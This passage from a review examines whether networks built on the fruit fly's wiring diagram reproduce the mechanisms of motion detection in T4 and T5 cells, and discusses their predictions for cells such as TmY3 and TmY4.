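| Omitted flash: its timing | Mimicked, judging by the mouse | Apply strychnine to salamander retinas at several flash rates, and silence the inhibitory channels in the network |
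| Latency coding | Undecided | Measure a ganglion cell's excitation and inhibition separately, with the ON pathway intact and then blocked |
| Motion reversal | Undecided | Block inhibition in the retina and check whether bursts come later when the bar turns further from the receptive field's centre |
| Motion anticipation | Undecided | Block inhibition in the retina and check whether the peak of activity moves back towards the trailing edge |

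## Worked case: motion detection in networks built on the fly's wiring

Unlike in the retinal network, each unit in a network built on the fruit fly's wiring can stand for one identified neuron, and each connection for synapses seen under an electron microscope. Researchers also know which of the fly's cells first signal the direction of motion, and have recorded from those cells' inputs one type at a time. This makes the fly the strictest test available of whether a network works the way a brain does.

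Nern, Loesche and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, mapped the wiring of an entire optic lobe, the part of the fly's brain that processes signals from one eye. They sorted its roughly 53,000 neurons into 732 types. Earlier maps of small parts of the lobe had shown that the motion-detecting cells, T4 and T5, receive different inputs at different places along their dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives signals. Nern and colleagues say this finding started a decade of experiments.

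T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each has four subtypes, a to d, one for each of four directions. T4c, for example, prefers upward motion. The eye is a grid of lenses with a column of neurons behind each, and a T4c cell draws on several neighbouring columns. A bright edge moving up reaches its main inputs in this order:

1. Mi9, on the lower side, inhibits T4c in the dark and stops when light arrives.
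2. Mi1 and Tm3, in the centre, excite T4c when the light gets brighter.
3. Mi4, on the upper side, inhibits T4c when the light gets brighter.

Mi9 and Mi4 swap positions in a T4 cell that prefers the opposite direction, as *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* explains.

### A network with 734 free parameters

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network of 64 cell types from the fly's motion pathways, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Each neuron's voltage V follows

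τ dV/dt = −V + V₀ + Σⱼ ασN·ReLU(Vⱼ),

where the sum runs over the neurons j that send it signals. N is the number of synapses from neuron j, taken from the wiring diagram. The sign σ is +1 if they excite and −1 if they inhibit, which the team worked out mostly from the transmitters that each cell type produces.

Training does not change N or σ. It sets α, the strength of one synapse, for each of 604 pairs of connected types, so ten synapses from Mi1 to T4 are always exactly twice as strong as five. It also sets the time constant τ and resting voltage V₀ for each of 65 types, counting the cell CT1 as two types because its parts in two regions work independently. This gives 604 + 2 × 65 = 734 free parameters. If training also set a separate strength for every relative position of the two connected cells, there would be 55,185.

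The training task was to estimate the motion at each point in clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion is known. Training used no recordings from real neurons. A small decoder estimates the motion from the model neurons' activity. It receives activity from only one instant at a time and can't detect motion by itself, so the model neurons must compare earlier and later light.

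Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 such networks and compared their responses with 26 earlier studies of flies. The median across networks gave the correct preference for light or dark in all 32 cell types where that preference was known, and the network with the lowest task error got 30 right. T4 and T5 became direction-selective and their main inputs did not, as in the fly. To compare direction tuning curves, the team scored each network at whichever of six speeds matched best, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it would at a fixed speed.

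### Three solutions for T4c

The team then grouped the 50 networks by how their T4c cells responded to film clips, and found three groups. They measured task error as the average distance between the estimated and true motion. In the group with the lowest average error, 5.297, T4c prefers upward motion, as it does in the fly. In another, T4c prefers downward motion, but the average error is 5.316, only 0.4% higher. In the remaining group, T4c has no preferred direction, and the average error is 5.357.

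In the reversed networks, the contrast preferences of Mi4 and Mi9 are swapped. This is possible even though all the networks share the same wiring, because synapse strengths and resting voltages can determine whether light raises or lowers a cell's voltage. To see why the swap reverses T4c's direction preference, suppose a bright edge has just reached the centre. Mi1 and Tm3 together contribute 3, and Mi4 and Mi9 each subtract 1 when active. If the edge is moving up, the lower column is already bright and the upper one is still dark; if it is moving down, the opposite is true.

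| Contrast preferences | Edge moving up | Edge moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Mi4 light, Mi9 dark (as in the fly) | 3 − 0 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 |
| Mi4 dark, Mi9 light | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 0 − 0 = 3 |
| Both light | 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 − 0 = 2 |

The last row shows one way in which a network could lose the preference altogether.

The swap probably hardly affects task performance because the decoder is trained with the rest of the network. Mi4 and Mi9 provide flanking inputs to all four T4 subtypes, so swapping them should reverse the preferred direction of every subtype. The decoder can then perform just as well by reading T4c activity as downward motion and T4d activity as upward motion.

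A recording from one cell type is enough to tell the two solutions apart. If an experimenter keeps only the networks in which T4c prefers upward motion, Mi4 and Mi9 also have the correct preferences in those networks. Similarly, a recording from Mi9 would have been enough to predict T4c's preferred direction. However, all 50 networks started from the same parameter values, so the wiring may allow other solutions that this ensemble missed.

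When no recordings are available, Lappalainen and colleagues suggest ranking networks by task error, because networks with lower errors tended to have more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs (r = 0.60). Later work makes this ranking look unreliable. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that no trained network had the right direction selectivity in all eight T4 and T5 subtypes. In the network with the lowest error, T4d preferred dark edges and was only weakly direction-selective. Substituting T4d from the second-best network fixed this, but choosing the substitute required already knowing T4d's correct selectivity, so the hybrid network no longer predicts it.

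*FlyHack* (2026) cites a retraining of these ensembles in which networks performed the task similarly, and performance did not reliably identify the ones whose tuning matched experiments. It also cites work by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, who found that wiring alone often does not determine a network's activity, but that adding recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can. T4c is a good example of such a neuron.

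### How much the wiring contributes

Networks with the full wiring but random values for the 734 parameters still predicted contrast preferences accurately, but they predicted direction poorly. A match on contrast preference is therefore weak evidence that training found the fly's mechanism.

The team also trained networks with less information about the wiring. Contrast preferences were accurate only when the team specified which connections excite and which inhibit. When the team supplied the connections between individual cells but let training set the synapse counts, T4 and T5 still became direction-selective to about the right degree, but their preferred directions were no longer accurate. Networks given only the connections between cell types made poor predictions overall.

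The training task also matters. When Nishiura (2025) trained the same kind of network to predict its future input rather than to estimate motion, T4 and T5 became only partly direction-selective.

Lappalainen and colleagues used ground-truth networks to test when wiring is enough to recover a mechanism. They trained networks with different shares of the possible connections to recognise handwritten digits. For each one, they trained a second network with the same connections and signs but new strengths, and compared the responses of corresponding units. The median correlation was 0.38 when 80% of the possible connections were present and 0.85 when only 10% were. When they also used rough estimates of the strengths, each off by up to half, it was above 0.9 at every share of connections. The fly network should fall between having no strength estimates and having rough ones, because synapse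 counts give relative strengths within a pair of cell types but not absolute ones.

This is good evidence that sparse wiring narrows the possibilities, but the simulation was probably an easy case. The sparse networks were made by pruning the weakest connections of trained networks, so which connections survived already reflected what those networks had learned. The copies also trained on exactly the same task as the originals, whereas nobody knows exactly what task shaped the fly. Even with a median of 0.85, a minority of units could respond quite differently, as T4c does in the reversed networks.

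The model's wiring is also less exact than its synapse counts make it look. According to the supplement to *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, the team pieced the wiring together from two partial datasets and left out most cells that spread across many columns. They also corrected the offset between Tm9 and T5 by hand, because their reconstruction had not fully captured it. They based the correction on published anatomy, not recordings, so it doesn't make the model's prediction of T5's direction selectivity circular. Nern and colleagues' complete map has more than ten times as many cell types, including well-connected ones that have received little attention. Some of these belong to the Pm family, which the network omits.

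Every column in the network is the same. Wernet and Silies (2026), in *Imprecision in Vision*, review evidence that cells of one type differ in their partners and relative numbers of synapses. *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* links T4's preferred directions to the grid of lenses, whose orientation changes across the eye. A network with one repeated column gives T4c the same preferred direction everywhere, so its predictions are about an average T4c cell. The predictions also depend on a single set of neuron dynamics, which is why *Connectomes*, a review of the field, calls such a simulation a "twin of the wiring" and not of the living brain.

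### How T4 combines its inputs

In the best group of networks, Mi1 and Tm3 excite T4c quickly, while Mi4 inhibits it later and from one side. The inhibition comes too late to cancel the excitation when an edge moves up, but coincides with it when the edge moves down. Voltage recordings by Gruntman, Romani and Reiser also show fast excitation and delayed, offset inhibition in real T4 cells.

To analyse these input currents, Lappalainen and colleagues kept only networks in which T4 and its inputs already had the right contrast preferences and T4 had the right direction preference. Those matches therefore aren't evidence here, but the timing of the currents is, because the team did not select networks for it.

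T5 works similarly in the network. CT1 supplies delayed inhibition, and Tm9 adds to the difference between directions. Braun's doctoral research supports this role for CT1, identifying it as the input crucial for suppressing T5's response to motion in the non-preferred direction. However, when the light at a single lens gets brighter, the voltage of Tm4, another major input to T5, falls in real flies but rises in the best group of networks. The T5 cells in those networks therefore produce the right output even though at least one intermediate quantity is wrong.

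The recordings differ on whether anything enhances the response to the preferred direction. Nothing does in the network, and Gruntman and colleagues found no enhancement in their voltage recordings. But *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly* (Haag, Arenz and colleagues, 2016), which stimulated single columns in sequence, reports both enhancement and suppression in T4, in different parts of the receptive field. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* (Haag, Mishra and Borst, 2017) reports both in all four subtypes of T4 and T5. The 2017 study measured calcium, which need not rise in proportion to voltage, so this difference in method may explain part of the disagreement.

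Groschner, Malis and colleagues found a step that the network's equation cannot carry out, reported in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* (2022). They recorded the voltages of T4 and five types of input cell in living flies. In the dark, Mi9 keeps channels in T4's membrane open, so excitation has little effect on the voltage. When a bright edge silences Mi9, the channels close and T4's electrical resistance rises to a peak of about 147% of its initial value, so the same excitation changes the voltage more.

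Groschner and colleagues modelled T4's voltage as V = Σ gE / Σ g, where g is each input's conductance (how open its channels are) and E is the voltage towards which that input pulls the cell. Their values for E are −21 mV for excitation, −71 mV for Mi9 and −65 mV for the membrane's constant leak, which has a conductance of 0.5. Suppose Mi9's conductance is 1 in the dark and that of excitation, when present, is 0.5.

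| State of the inputs | T4's voltage | Rise from darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, with Mi9 active | −69 mV | 0 |
| Excitation, with Mi9 still active | −57 mV | 12 mV |
| Mi9 silent, without excitation | −65 mV | 4 mV |
| Excitation, with Mi9 silent | −43 mV | 26 mV |

A cell that added the two effects would rise by only 16 mV. The network's T4 can only add them, but its output may still look multiplicative because its voltage passes through ReLU. If the threshold were 10 mV above the dark level, an adding cell would output 2 for excitation alone, 0 for the silencing of Mi9 alone and 6 for both together, which is more than the sum of the separate outputs. Comparing voltages before ReLU would distinguish this from actual multiplication.

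Another test is to remove the connection from Mi9 to T4 in the network and see whether the T4 units' tuning broadens as much as it does in the fly. When Groschner and colleagues reduced the receptor through which Mi9 inhibits T4, the cells' response to edges moving 60° away from the preferred direction rose from about 73% to 90% of their response to the preferred direction.

Newer recordings show that the direction selectivity of T4 and T5 also depends on inhibition further upstream. Henning, Ketkar and colleagues (2026) blocked C2 and C3, two inhibitory cell types that send signals back towards the eye (*Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila*). T4 and T5 became less direction-selective, mainly because they responded more to motion in non-preferred directions. T4 also responded strongly to full-screen flashes, which normally evoke almost no response.

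C2 has no direct connection to T4. Blocking C2 made Mi1's response larger and later, which probably accounts for some of the effect. An explanation of T4 that covers only its direct inputs therefore doesn't explain Mi1's timing. The network includes C2 and C3, so researchers could silence them there too. If Mi1's timing did not change, the network would be producing that timing differently from the fly.

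For T4, the evidence supports the claim that the best networks implement the fly's arrangement of fast excitation and delayed inhibition from the right cells, but not the stronger claim that they combine those signals as T4 does. For T5, even the claim about which cells provide the input holds only if it excludes Tm4.

### Predictions for cells without recordings

A network built on wiring is most useful for cells that nobody has recorded. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) estimated that visual responses had been recorded for less than 20% of the optic lobe's own cell types.

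Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, recorded from 43 cell types to test how well wiring predicts responses. Wiring predicted orientation tuning accurately but receptive field size surprisingly poorly. Strong inputs also had a disproportionately large influence. The fly network can partly account for this because synapses can be stronger between some pairs of cell types than others, but within each pair, connection strength stays proportional to synapse count.

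One of Lappalainen and colleagues' new predictions is that a cell type called TmY3 detects motion independently of T4 and T5. The networks fall into four groups according to how TmY3 responds. TmY3 prefers bright edges moving from front to back or downwards in one group and from back to front in another, and has no preferred direction in the other two. Only the front-to-back group, which also has the lowest task error, gives all of TmY3's main inputs their known contrast preferences; the other groups give Mi9 the wrong one. Existing recordings thus favour the front-to-back group's prediction for TmY3, which researchers had yet to characterise. A recording from TmY3 itself would test that prediction.

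Two analyses of the fly's wiring lead to different predictions about TmY4. In many of the best networks, TmY4 responds selectively to moving bright edges, perhaps because it receives input from T4. Seung instead traced TmY4's inputs without simulating the circuit. TmY4 receives strong input from Tm1, which responds to darkening, and those Tm1 cells lie roughly along a horizontal line. Seung therefore predicts that TmY4 responds to dark horizontal patterns and helps the fly see shapes. Both predictions could be right, since one cell can respond to orientation and to motion. Showing a fly a stationary dark bar at several angles, then a bright edge moving in several directions, would test each separately.
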